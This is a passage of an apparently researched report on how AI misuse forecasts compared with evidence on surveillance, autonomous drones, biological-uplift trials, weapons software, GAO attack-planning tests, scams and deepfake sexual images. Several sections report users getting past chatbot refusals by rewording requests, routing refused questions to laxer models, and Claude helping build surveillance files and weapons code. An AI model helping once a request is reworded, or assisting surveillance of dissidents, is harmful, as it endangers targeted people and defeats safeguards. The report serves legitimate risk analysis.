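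Agents could also weaken the argument about distribution. Reaching people is expensive partly because somebody has to run the accounts and answer replies, and an agent can do both. The Malaysian platform made new accounts behave like ordinary users for a while before using them. The Iranian exiles' agent kept files of approved sources, banned words and ways to avoid detection, so it could continue without a person directing each session. If agents make long conversations with strangers cheap, the large effects in the experiments become more relevant to real campaigns. Campaigns would still have to find people willing to talk, which most have so far failed to do.

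### Surveillance

Brundage and colleagues thought the political threats they forecast, including the automated analysis of images and sound to suppress dissent, would be most serious in authoritarian states. A government can collect far more messages, photographs and phone records than its officers can examine, so the number of analysts often limits surveillance. AI can remove this limit directly, but the extra text it produces for propagandists doesn't bring them more readers.

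Anthropic's surveillance cases from 2026 fit the prediction closely, except that most involved written material. An intelligence unit in China that monitors religious groups had once needed many teams of analysts, but with an AI assistant, a single office produced thousands of investigations a month. It compiled files on Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists, leaders of Taiwan's Presbyterian Church and members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. Each file had a section for anything the state could use as leverage over the person.

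Police action against critics would confirm the 2018 scenario, and another Chinese case came closest to showing it. Claude first refused to write a weekly report for what Chinese officials call "stability maintenance". The user, apparently a police academy student, then reworded the request and got advice that named ten private citizens for "control". The measures included monitoring people closely and stopping them before they could file complaints with the authorities. Anthropic does not say whether the police acted on the advice. A state security bureau also asked for the route and meeting point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver, and wrote a manual so its other staff could use AI in the same way.

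AI also made up for missing language skills. An operator who probably worked for Chinese state security, but knew no Arabic, tried to recruit informants among people in Syria with access to Uyghur soldiers. Claude drafted messages in the local dialect and translated the replies as they arrived. The operator had used it to search messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups for people with money troubles or with relatives still in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where most Uyghurs live. Claude refused some of the worst requests, including help with covert interrogation.

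One security organisation in Iran claimed to have profiled 6,388 people in a year. It used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition accounts. A related unit built a browser extension that looked like a guide to prayer times but collected the identities of social media users. Private companies also sell such services. Anthropic stopped S2T, an apparent Israeli-Singaporean vendor, while S2T was testing a system that sorted social media users in Iran and the Gulf by location, social group and political loyalty.

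The largest system was in Mali, where a single consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. The platform monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks, can identify people by voice even if they change cards, and produces a file on any phone number. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but the consultant had the court-order check removed from the part that writes the files. Anthropic closed the consultant's account, but this did not stop the platform, because it runs on the agency's own computers with its own AI model.

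This case probably involves the greatest uplift, since building a national interception system would normally take a team of engineers, but nobody has measured the uplift. Anthropic sees what people ask Claude to do, but usually can't see who was later questioned or arrested, or whether older software would have found the same people. The files may also contain mistakes, which could be as dangerous for the people in them as accurate information.

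Surveillance nevertheless seems to have drawn less attention than disinformation. All six lists of risks compared above include the manipulation of opinion, but only three include surveillance. Researchers have run persuasion experiments with tens of thousands of participants, while the evidence on AI-assisted surveillance comes mostly from investigations like Anthropic's. Yet Anthropic's selection of cases for 2026 includes about as many surveillance operations as influence operations, though this is only a rough comparison. One likely reason is that voters and journalists in democracies can see propaganda, which has to be public to work, while most people in a police file never find out that it exists.

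## Did the warnings about weapons and physical attacks hold up?

In 2018 the main worry about physical attacks was drones. Islamic State and Hamas had already attacked with human-piloted drones, and Brundage and colleagues expected AI to let one person do far more damage with drones. A drone carrying explosives could strike precisely from far away, which had once required something like a cruise missile. Free software could already recognise faces, plan routes and coordinate groups of machines. Brundage and colleagues also thought attackers could turn service robots into weapons, either by buying one, as with the exploding cleaning robot in their fictional scenario, or by hacking one.

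### Drones in Ukraine

The best evidence on these predictions comes from Russia's war against Ukraine. An ordinary attack drone depends on a radio link to its pilot, and jamming can cut the link just before the drone reaches its target. The BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* describes how Ukrainian soldiers get around this with software that locks on to a target and flies the drone the last few hundred metres without the pilot.

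The gain seems large. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, an early 2025 study by the American think tank CSIS, found that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10 to 20 percent to about 70 to 80 percent. An army could often use one or two drones for a target that used to need eight or nine. The study is based on dozens of interviews with military officials and drone manufacturers, who have reason to speak well of the technology, so the true gain may be smaller.

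The same software reduces the skill a pilot needs. Soldiers could learn to use the autonomous features in half an hour to a day, whereas drone pilots once needed many hours of flying. This is close to the 2018 prediction that AI would give unskilled people abilities that used to take long training, although its example was a self-aiming rifle.

AI drones were still rare in 2024. Ukraine began buying 10,000 of them that year, about half of one percent of the nearly 2 million drones it built. According to Trench Art, a publication that covers the war, AI targeting reached short-range drones on a large scale in 2025 and longer-range ones in 2026.

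It is less clear how often weapons have selected human targets on their own. CSIS found no fully autonomous weapons on the battlefield in early 2025 and reported that people still made the decision to strike. A Ukrainian test may already have been an exception. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) cites a *New Scientist* report in which a Ukrainian manufacturer confirmed the test, which had taken place two years earlier. Ten drones reportedly flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy whatever they found, and killed two Russian soldiers. The test was a one-off, and Ukraine's rules forbid fully autonomous targeting at the final stage. Two months after *Line Crossed?*, Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) still treated the deaths as unconfirmed.

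Russia has moved in the same direction. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* reports that in October 2025 Ukrainian forces intercepted a Russian drone that identifies and selects its own targets. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026 with drones that used autonomous guidance. Some Russian designs can find and strike targets without an operator, but the drones over Kyiv may not have done so. A Ukrainian drone programmer quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* described current drones as having "task-level autonomy", meaning that they handle jobs such as tracking and final guidance. But President Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as soon as 2027, according to Kakissis (2026) in *How AI drones are influencing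 the course of the Ukraine war*.

The prediction about swarms is the easiest to mistake for a success. Drones in a swarm communicate, make decisions and adapt together. In early 2025, CSIS knew only of small experiments with such swarms. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) criticizes the routine use of the word for any large Russian drone attack. Such an attack can do terrible damage, but it doesn't confirm the prediction if each drone follows its own route.

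General-purpose models had little to do with most of this. Ukrainian companies train small models on small datasets for jobs such as recognising vehicles, because the models have to run on cheap chips inside drones that will probably be destroyed. They often start from free computer-vision software. The 2018 assumption that each task would have its own tool has therefore held up well for drones, though it failed badly for fraud and hacking.

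The forecast was less accurate about who would use them. Its physical scenarios were mostly about terrorists, assassins and small groups, while the best-documented users are two armies. We can learn little from a war between states about how often terrorists have used autonomous drones, or about repurposed service robots. In December 2024 Ukraine attacked Russian positions with dozens of armed ground robots and drones and no infantry, but people steered the machines remotely.

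### How concern moved to biology and chemistry

None of the 2018 scenarios involved a poison or a pathogen. *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) describes an experiment with an American company's model for proposing new medicines. The model normally avoided molecules likely to be toxic, but for a conference on chemical and biological weapons, the company's researchers made it favour toxicity instead. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules that met their threshold. Some were known chemical weapons, and others were new molecules that the model predicted would be at least as toxic.

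This is one of the clearest cases of dual use, because a model must be able to recognise toxic molecules to avoid them. But the researchers did not make any of the new molecules, and a prediction of toxicity can be wrong. Working chemical weapons have also existed for a century, so a lack of ideas was probably not what stopped most would-be poisoners. The model was also a specialised tool that took expertise in chemistry and machine learning to run.

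With chatbots, people no longer needed that expertise to ask questions. *Can Large Language Models Democratize Access to Dual-Use Biotechnology?* (Soice et al., 2023) describes the MIT exercise, in which students with no scientific training spent an hour questioning chatbots. The chatbots suggested four potential pandemic pathogens and gave general advice on how someone might obtain and make them. Nobody tested whether the students could have followed the advice.

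Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives two main reasons for worrying about biology in particular. An infectious disease, unlike a bomb, can spread far beyond its first victims. Laboratory supplies have also become cheaper and more standardised, which has removed some practical obstacles. In addition, a chatbot, unlike a website, can respond when something goes wrong halfway through a procedure. Anthropic still describes an AI-assisted biological attack as improbable, and says its staff disagree about how large the risk is.

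### Information, skill and materials

Much of the disagreement is about what stops people from making such weapons now. An attacker needs at least information, skill and materials. The information includes which agent to choose and what steps to follow, and much of it is in libraries or online, mixed with a good deal that is wrong. The skill comes from working in a lab, where a scientist learns, for example, to tell from the look of a sample that a reaction has finished. Researchers call this tacit knowledge, because people find it hard to put into words and often leave it out of written instructions. The materials include equipment, ingredients and a suitable place to work. An attacker with all three would still have to produce enough of the agent, release it effectively and avoid arrest.

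Suppose, purely for illustration, that someone has a 50 percent chance of getting the information right, a 10 percent chance of having or acquiring the skill, and a 20 percent chance of obtaining the materials. If the three are independent, the chance of success is:

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.01, or 1 percent

A chatbot that supplied perfect information could at most double this to 2 percent. One that could also teach the skill perfectly would raise it to 20 percent. The real numbers are unknown, but people who think information is the main obstacle have more reason to worry about chatbots than those who think it is skill or materials. The risk therefore depends largely on whether a chatbot can teach skills that people normally learn by doing.

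### Trials on paper

The first trials tested whether AI helped people plan attacks. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND had 36 people, in small teams, play terrorists planning a biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had a language model from 2023. Experts found no statistically significant difference in how workable the two groups' plans were, and the plans made with AI also had major flaws. Safeguards blocked some requests, so the trial may have understated what the models could do.

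OpenAI published a similar trial the same month, in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*. The 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students who took part all had internet access, and half of each group could also use GPT-4. The biologists used a version that did not refuse requests. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the average accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points and of the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, but each comparison group had only 25 people, so the trial could easily have missed a modest effect. The larger gain for the biologists suggests, though far from conclusively, that expertise may help people get more out of a model.

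Both trials are now mainly of historical interest. Anthropic later gave people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and biodefence experts graded the plans. People who had Claude without its safeguards scored much higher than those with only the internet and made substantially fewer critical mistakes, especially if they had the Opus 4 model from 2025.

By then models were also doing better than experts on difficult tests. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) contains 322 questions about problems in virology laboratories, many of them with pictures. Virologists with internet access got an average of 22 percent right on questions chosen to fit their specialties. OpenAI's o3 model got 44 percent. Anthropic reports that Claude went from below the experts' level on this test to comfortably above it within a year.

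AI also helps novices with work they can do at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices without them, and beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But the models alone often did better than the novices using them. Some novices evidently failed to get the models' best answers or to recognise them.

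Scoring well on these tests is far from being able to produce a usable weapon. Experts write the questions, so each one already contains a clear description of the problem and the relevant facts. Somebody alone in a laboratory first has to notice that something has gone wrong and then describe it well enough for the model to help. The tests also leave out handling samples and buying materials. And a score of 44 percent can be high relative to experts but still means that most answers are wrong, which matters a lot in a procedure with twenty steps.

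### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Testing hands-on skill takes much longer. In 2024 Anthropic tested eight people on basic procedures and saw no sign that Claude helped. But everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet, so Anthropic suspected that tacit knowledge was less of an obstacle than many had thought.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest trial so far, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, access to a well-equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Participants worked alone and received a goal for each task but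 no instructions. They also had to work out which supplies they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones.

Three of the five tasks formed the core of the trial. Together they modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but the virus used is not known to cause disease. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
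|---|---|---|
| Experts' and forecasters' prediction for finishing the core tasks | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Finished the core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among those who attended almost every session | 62.5% | 79.7% |

Only nine people finished the core tasks, five without AI and four with it, which was not a statistically significant difference. AI clearly seemed to help with only one task, growing cells. The gain was not quite significant among all participants (P = 0.059) but was significant among regular attenders (P = 0.025), and people with AI succeeded about six days sooner. They also got further on average in every task. Hong and colleagues pooled all the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

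The records explain some of this. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often got details of DNA assembly wrong. Participants with AI asked for materials sooner, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because a video can show what careful laboratory work looks like. Over the weeks, participants with AI came to find AI less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

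The result is mixed evidence on Anthropic's suspicion about tacit knowledge. More than half the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher, which Hong and colleagues had not expected, but nearly everyone failed the other core tasks. So some practical skills are easier to learn than experts had assumed, and others are harder.

### What a null result leaves open

The trial found no significant difference, but that doesn't show that AI had no effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for many more people to finish the core tasks. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. The estimate for those tasks alone is compatible with AI having made success anywhere from a quarter as likely to more than twice as likely. The trial does make it unlikely that these models turned these novices into competent virologists.

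The trial's relevance to current models is limited because the models it tested are now more than a year old. Most of the trial used models such as Claude Opus 4 and o3, since GPT-5 arrived only in its last weeks. By September 2026, Anthropic said it could no longer give the assurance about its current models that it had given about those of 2025. Models have since improved at many kinds of scientific work, but only another laboratory trial could show whether better models would still have the same difficulty showing a beginner how to do something by hand.

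Experts may also be more important to study than novices. Someone with training in biology already has much of the practical skill, can recognise a bad answer and knows what to ask next. Experts therefore have less to gain from a model but start much closer to being dangerous. In a trial reported in Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates wrote much better plans for a catastrophic biological scenario with the model than with the internet alone, although none of the plans was fully workable. This trial also tested written plans rather than laboratory work. Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial with experts, which is probably the biggest gap in this evidence.

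The laboratory trial may also have overstated the danger. Hong and colleagues supplied the equipment and materials, simplified some tasks and separated the steps, so even the nine people who finished had not carried out a complete project by themselves. They also did not have to hide their work from the police.

### Five research projects with unclear aims

Trials can't show whether anyone is trying to use AI for biological weapons. In September 2026 Anthropic became, as far as it knew, the first company to publish evidence of possible attempts to use its own service this way. It described five cases and withheld the names of the laboratories and countries. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic did not claim that they intended harm.

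In the first case, Anthropic's biological filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The project would have altered a virus to spread more easily and evade immunity. That could help people develop vaccines, but it could also make the virus more dangerous. The application presented the researchers as civilians, although they planned to do the work at a military institute. The request came through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to American models. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days and later set up the platform to send questions Claude would refuse to a less restrictive model.

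Over several weeks and thousands of messages, the second user planned research on how a dangerous animal virus adapts to mammals. The filters on Anthropic's stronger models restricted this person to its weakest ones, which mostly helped with data analysis, study design and editing. Anthropic judged the uplift limited. It was more concerned that the laboratory probably had the virus.

Claude gave the most extensive help in the third case. A customer of another reseller had Opus 5 draft an entire grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, the experiments and the statistics. The project would investigate how a family of viruses disables the immune system, with the stated aim of weakening a virus. The filters allowed the work because of this aim, though the same knowledge could help someone make a virus stronger.

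The last two cases involved toxins, which cannot spread from person to person. One researcher built a catalogue of animal venoms and a system for designing new molecules from them. The stated goal was painkillers and other medicines, but the catalogue also covered molecules that paralyse. The other researcher redesigned toxins for a national programme and told Claude to keep the descriptions in progress reports vague. Anthropic's filters hardly interfered with either researcher, because Anthropic had designed them to keep novices away from known weapons rather than to assess experts' work on new molecules.

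The secrecy is not necessarily a sign of guilt. Anthropic does not offer its models in the countries concerned, so a scientist there would have to hide even to get help with a harmless project. This explains the vague progress reports less well, though scientists sometimes keep results confidential for commercial or military reasons unrelated to making weapons.

Even scientists may not know what their work is for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, a secret Soviet programme that employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. Anthropic therefore wants to reserve its models' strongest biological abilities for users whose identity and work it has checked.

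The five cases were also unusual. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The findings suggest that scientists doing risky research want these models enough to get around the controls, and that AI can already save them time. Anthropic did not take them as evidence that an AI-assisted biological attack was imminent.

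### Software for weapons

The purpose was much clearer in six cases involving conventional weapons, which Anthropic described in the same report.

| Who | What they used Claude for | How far they got |
|---|---|---|
| A group in northern Yemen | Guidance software for rockets and missiles | Fired a test rocket, apparently without success |
| Freelancers in Russia | Software for a swarm of attack drones | Ran simulations and loaded code onto real circuit boards |
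| A user linked to a Chinese defence manufacturer | Specifications for a weapon against torpedoes | Wrote a proposal of more than 200 pages |
| A Chinese defence researcher | Software for planning attacks on radar and air defences | Made 12 versions and added targets in Taiwan |
| A purchasing manager at a Moscow design bureau | Buying restricted goods through other countries | Wrote to suppliers and drafted tender documents |
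| A Chinese defence intelligence writer | Research on foreign directed-energy weapons | Drafted briefings for senior officials |

The Yemeni group used Claude Code in place of human software engineers. It ran several copies at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third checking the code. Within hours of the failed rocket test, the group returned to ask Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but missed others. By the time of the bans, the group had built simulation software that works without Claude.

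The Russian drone project was the closest to the 2018 scenarios, and it was run by a small team rather than an army. The team intended the drones to share information, choose their own targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision. A small language model on board would decide when to attack, observe or return. This is one of the few known designs in which a language model would control the weapon as well as help to build it. The team trained other AI on combat footage from Ukraine to recognise targets. Anthropic linked nine accounts to the group, eight of which had done only ordinary freelance work.

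According to Anthropic, the people building weapons already had the hardware and knew how to use it. Claude replaced software engineers and sped up paperwork, which is the same kind of help that hackers got. This does not show that someone without a workshop could build a missile, but a small group with a workshop may now need fewer specialists in fields such as missile guidance, who are presumably hard to recruit in northern Yemen.

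The Moscow case involved dual use in the export-law sense. The manager wanted restricted European-made goods and wrote emails that concealed who would receive them. Each request looked ordinary by itself, which made the scheme hard to detect.

People can also use AI to choose targets for weapons they already have. In a case that Anthropic classified as surveillance, a user connected with Iran compiled handbooks for targeting American naval forces in the region. The handbooks combined public information on ship positions with names of personnel taken from photo captions. Anthropic does not report any attack based on the handbooks.

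### What the auditors got from four chatbots

People can carry out bombings and attacks on power supplies without a virologist or a missile programme. In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested whether the four most popular chatbots, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, would help plan such attacks. It did not tell the companies at the time. Staff tested two of the chatbots, chosen at random, on planning a bomb attack meant to kill many people, and the other two on planning an attack on the electricity grid. *Artificial Intelligence: Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reports the results.

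All four services produced plans that GAO considered feasible, with specific places to attack, in less than 12 hours each. GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, but only as far as it safely could. It did not reveal which service gave which answers. It tested each service only once, so the results would be a poor basis for ranking the companies.

The tests showed that this misuse was plausible, in Goldstein and Sastry's terms, but they are weaker evidence of marginal risk. GAO acknowledges that the information was not new and says the chatbots' contribution was to combine it in hours instead of weeks or months. That would save a lot of time, but GAO's summary does not mention a comparison team that planned the same attacks without AI. GAO's investigators may also have been better than most criminals at judging which answers were sound. An attacker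 with a plan for a bombing would still need to build the device and get it to the target unnoticed.

The findings about safeguards are more worrying. Each service at some point refused a request, removed information or suspended an account, and each time GAO got past the obstacle with techniques that were already common. These responses create a record that could lead the police to a real attacker, but only if someone at the company reads it within the hours it takes to finish a plan. The companies said they would keep improving their safeguards.

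## Which common harms were underrated?

Fraud and faked sexual images reach many more people than bombings or power grid attacks like those in GAO's test plans. Forecasters predicted AI-assisted fraud early, and the London workshop ranked impersonation above every other AI crime, though lawmakers later left it out of their lists of what makes a model dangerous. Faked sexual images were already spreading when the main forecasts came out, but forecasters mostly discussed them as a sign of some other problem.

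### Fake voices and faces

In 2018, Brundage and colleagues expected chatbots to win people's trust through long conversations and perhaps eventually to pose as someone else in a video chat. They also used voice imitation as their example of an ability that might be too risky to publish in full, because the company Lyrebird was reportedly about to sell it as a service. Techdirt's *Get Ready for Deepfakes to be Used in Financial Scams* (2020) warned that criminals might soon use deepfakes to steal money. It appeared a month after scammers hijacked the Twitter accounts of Barack Obama and dozens of other public figures, in a scam that needed no AI and fooled only a few hundred people.

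The first well-known case of suspected voice-cloning fraud came in March 2019, a month after the London workshop. The head of a British energy company transferred €220,000 after a phone call from someone who sounded like the chief executive of its German parent company. The company's insurer believed the criminals had copied the voice with AI, but nobody published proof, and a good human mimic might have made the call.

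The use of AI is much clearer in the Arup case. In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received an email about a secret transaction. The employee suspected fraud but was reassured by a video call with deepfakes of the chief financial officer and several colleagues, and sent the criminals about 200 million Hong Kong dollars (25 million US dollars).

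This fulfilled the video-chat prediction six years later. The London delegates had thought impersonation would work best against individuals rather than institutions. They may have been right about how often it works, but a single deceived employee can hand over far more money than most families have.

Arup's loss was also unusually large. In business email compromise, criminals pose as a manager or supplier to redirect a company's payments, usually without any video. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), victims lost about $123,000 per complaint on average, so Arup lost roughly 200 times as much.

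### How much of the loss is due to AI?

In its report on complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), the FBI counted AI-related crime separately for the first time. The table compares those figures with the totals. The AI-related figure for investment fraud comes from iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, and the AI-related figure for older victims comes from AARP, an American organisation for older people.

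| 2025 | All complaints | AI-related | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of complaints | 1,008,597 | 22,364 | 2.2% |
| Total losses | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |
| Average loss per complaint | $20,699 | About $39,900 | |
| Losses to investment fraud | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Losses of older people | $7.7 billion | $352 million | 4.6% |

The average loss was almost twice as high in AI-related cases, but this doesn't show that AI makes a scam twice as profitable, because investment fraud, which tends to cause large losses, accounted for about 71 percent of AI-related losses and only 41 percent of all losses. Older people's share of AI-related losses was close to their share of all losses, so there is little sign in these figures that AI has shifted losses towards them, even though scammers often target them with cloned voices of relatives in trouble.

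The AI-related total could be too low or too high. It covers complaints that referred to AI, and a victim who never realised that a chatbot had written the messages would have no reason to mention it. The FBI said the figures might be too low, according to iTnews. But some victims may blame AI for a call that a person made, and many of the scams would have gone ahead without AI.

The number of scams that involve AI is also a different matter from how much money AI adds. Suppose that scams using AI caused 20 percent of all losses, and that AI raised their takings by a quarter. Without AI they would have taken 80 percent as much, so the extra loss would be:

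0.20 × (1 − 0.80) = 0.04, or 4 percent of the total

A survey of criminals' tools could find that criminals used AI in crimes that caused 20% of losses, even if removing AI would prevent only 4% of all losses. These figures are hypothetical, and the real ones are unknown.

By the FBI's count, AI does not explain most of the recent growth in reported losses, which rose by about $4.3 billion from 2024 to 2025. The FBI recorded $893 million in AI-related losses in 2025 and had no earlier figure for comparison. Even if AI-related losses had been zero in 2024, they would account for only about a fifth of the rise. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* dates the release of the 2025 figures to 6 April 2026, so the 2026 totals will probably not appear until 2027.

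The Consumer Federation of America put the true cost of online scams and crimes to Americans in 2025 at $148.2 billion, and the cost of AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Both figures are about seven times the FBI's. The federation based its estimate on the FBI's data and seems to have scaled both figures up by a similar factor to account for unreported crimes. If so, its estimate adds no new evidence about AI's share.

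### Chatbots in romance and investment scams

Cryptocurrency investment scams cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, more than any other type of fraud the FBI recorded. The scammer usually makes contact through a text message, an advertisement or a dating app, builds trust over a long period, and steers the victim to a fake trading site that shows imaginary profits. Victims who try to withdraw their money are told to pay taxes and fees first. Criminal organisations in Southeast Asia run many of these schemes and force trafficked people to do the work.

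Romance scams require a lot of conversation, often in a language the scammer speaks badly. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that an operation very likely based in Cambodia had used its models for these conversations. The scammers advertised a fake dating service on social media to Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist asked each man what kind of woman and relationship he wanted, then sent him to Telegram.

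On Telegram, human workers took over much of the conversation, with some automated help. A "mentor" used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pressing the victim to complete a series of tasks, each costing more than the last. One man received a letter demanding 20.5 million rupiah to correct an invented data error. When a victim had apparently paid as much as he could, the scammers blocked him.

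The scammers also used ChatGPT for office work. It translated between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff, analysed accounts, and wrote daily reports listing how much the scammers hoped to take from each victim in a final payment, which they called the "kill". Some gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked it for tax advice.

OpenAI thought the operation was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. The scammers' own messages suggested that they took in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this, and scam workers may exaggerate to their supervisors. OpenAI thought the targeted advertisements had done much to bring in victims. More generally, it judged that a scam's success depended heavily on how the scammers reached people, however much AI they used.

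A second operation, also very likely in Cambodia, targeted people who had already lost money. It invented at least six law firms that promised to recover the money, and used ChatGPT mostly to translate messages or make them sound like a lawyer's. It also generated fake bar association cards. One website linked to the scam imitated IC3, the centre that collects the FBI's loss figures, so some victims may have contacted the scammers believing they were reporting a crime.

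Researchers had anticipated this mix of people and machines. *Artificial Intelligence Crime*, a 2019 review of academic work, doubted that the chatbots of the time could manipulate one person for long. It suggested that a criminal could use bots to contact many people, then have a person take over with a bot's help. But it mainly predicted that criminals would use the victim's trust to collect personal data, forge an identity and deceive a bank, whereas victims of the Cambodian schemes sent the money themselves.

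Scams may come to need less human work. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients*, tested AI agents that operate real phones by tapping and typing. In one test, an agent built on GPT-5.4 posted fake ticket offers under concert posts, then read a target's profile and wrote that person a tailored message. On a set of 50 harmful tasks, which also covered misuse other than scams, a small open-weight model completed 39, taking an average of 58 seconds each, compared with 78 seconds for people doing them by hand. The tests show that agents can do some of a scam worker's routine tasks, but not that they can keep up a false romance for months or that gangs already use them this way.

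### Sexual images of real people

In 2019 Deeptrace, a company that tracked deepfakes, counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and found that 96 percent were pornographic. The people in the pornographic videos were women, and four websites devoted to such videos had received more than 134 million views. Security researchers focused mostly on political deepfakes, although these were a tiny share of the total.

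Forecasters already knew about these videos. The 2018 report gave them one paragraph, as did *Artificial Intelligence Crime* a year later, which covered them under harassment and noted that many were pornographic. It devoted a whole section to sexual offences, but this discussed whether sex robots and chatbots might encourage people to commit them. It found no evidence that anyone was selling robots designed to simulate rape. The paper was a review of existing research, so the imbalance probably reflects what academics had chosen to study.

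To make a face-swap at that time, a user needed a video to alter, had to train a neural network on footage of the victim, and often waited hours for a result. This effort limited how many people would do it and made celebrities more likely victims, because there was plenty of footage of them.

From 2022, image generators with open weights removed much of the work of making fake sexual images of real people. A user could describe a picture in words or alter a single photograph, so anyone with a photo on social media could become a victim. People fine-tuned the models on sexual images and shared the results. Others used the models to build "nudifier" apps that required no technical skill.

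People also used the same models to make sexual images of children. In autumn 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material and gets it removed, examined a dark-web forum where users had posted more than 20,000 AI-generated images in one month. Its analysts judged nearly 3,000 of them criminal under British law. The IWF then found 13 AI-generated videos in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025.

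These counts cover only what the IWF found, and the forum images are not comparable with the later videos. Analysts may also have looked harder for AI material as concern grew. But better searching is unlikely to explain a rise from 13 to 3,440 in one year, and video generators improved greatly over the same period. Some of this material uses the faces of real children, including children who had already been abused.

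The Grok affair showed that large-scale abuse did not require open weights. Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into the social network X. Around the start of January 2026, users began replying to women's photographs by asking Grok to undress them, and it posted the altered pictures publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children.

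The group based its estimate on a sample of 20,000 images. It did not separate altered photographs of real people from pictures Grok had made from scratch, so the number of victims is unknown. The case was unusual because the photographs, the tool and the audience were all on one service. The company controlled the model and could have blocked the requests from the start. It first limited image generation on X to paying users, then said it would stop Grok from putting real people in revealing clothing.

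Lawmakers have acted against these images more directly than against AI-assisted fraud, which was already illegal. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. After the Grok affair, the British government brought into force a law that makes it an offence to create them, even if nobody else sees them. The European ban on nudifier apps goes further by applying to the tool.

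### Why forecasters looked elsewhere

The choice of participants probably had some effect. Brundage and colleagues list 36 people who attended the Oxford workshop in 2017. Eleven had ties to the Future of Humanity Institute or the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which study threats to humanity as a whole. The list includes no one identified as being from a police force, a consumer group or an organisation for victims of abuse. Brundage and colleagues recognised that they needed a wider range of people, and one of their four main recommendations was to involve civil society, businesses and the public.

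The 2019 London workshop offers a rough comparison, because police officers and people from finance and retail took part. Participants ranked impersonation, phishing and blackmail near the top, which suggests that people who deal with crime are good at anticipating fraud. But their ranking had no category for faked sexual images either. The organisers mentioned "sextortion" only as a crude scam whose sender falsely claims to have a compromising video, and they suspected that few people paid.

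In 2025 the FBI received more than 75,000 reports of sextortion, a category that by then included both bluffs and threats to publish real pictures. The FBI does not say how many involved AI. Financial loss is a poor measure of this kind of harm. People under 20 made 11,316 of the reports and lost an average of about $115 each, while people aged 60 and over lost about $2,400 each. A ranking by financial loss would give little weight to sextortion of teenagers, although criminals often threaten to send the pictures to everyone the victim knows.

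Forecasters were interested in states and public life, which also influenced the questions they asked about deepfakes. Brundage and colleagues asked whether citizens could still trust a video of a politician, so they looked at ways to detect forgeries and certify genuine recordings. These defences might protect an election, but they do little for a woman humiliated by a picture everyone knows is fake.

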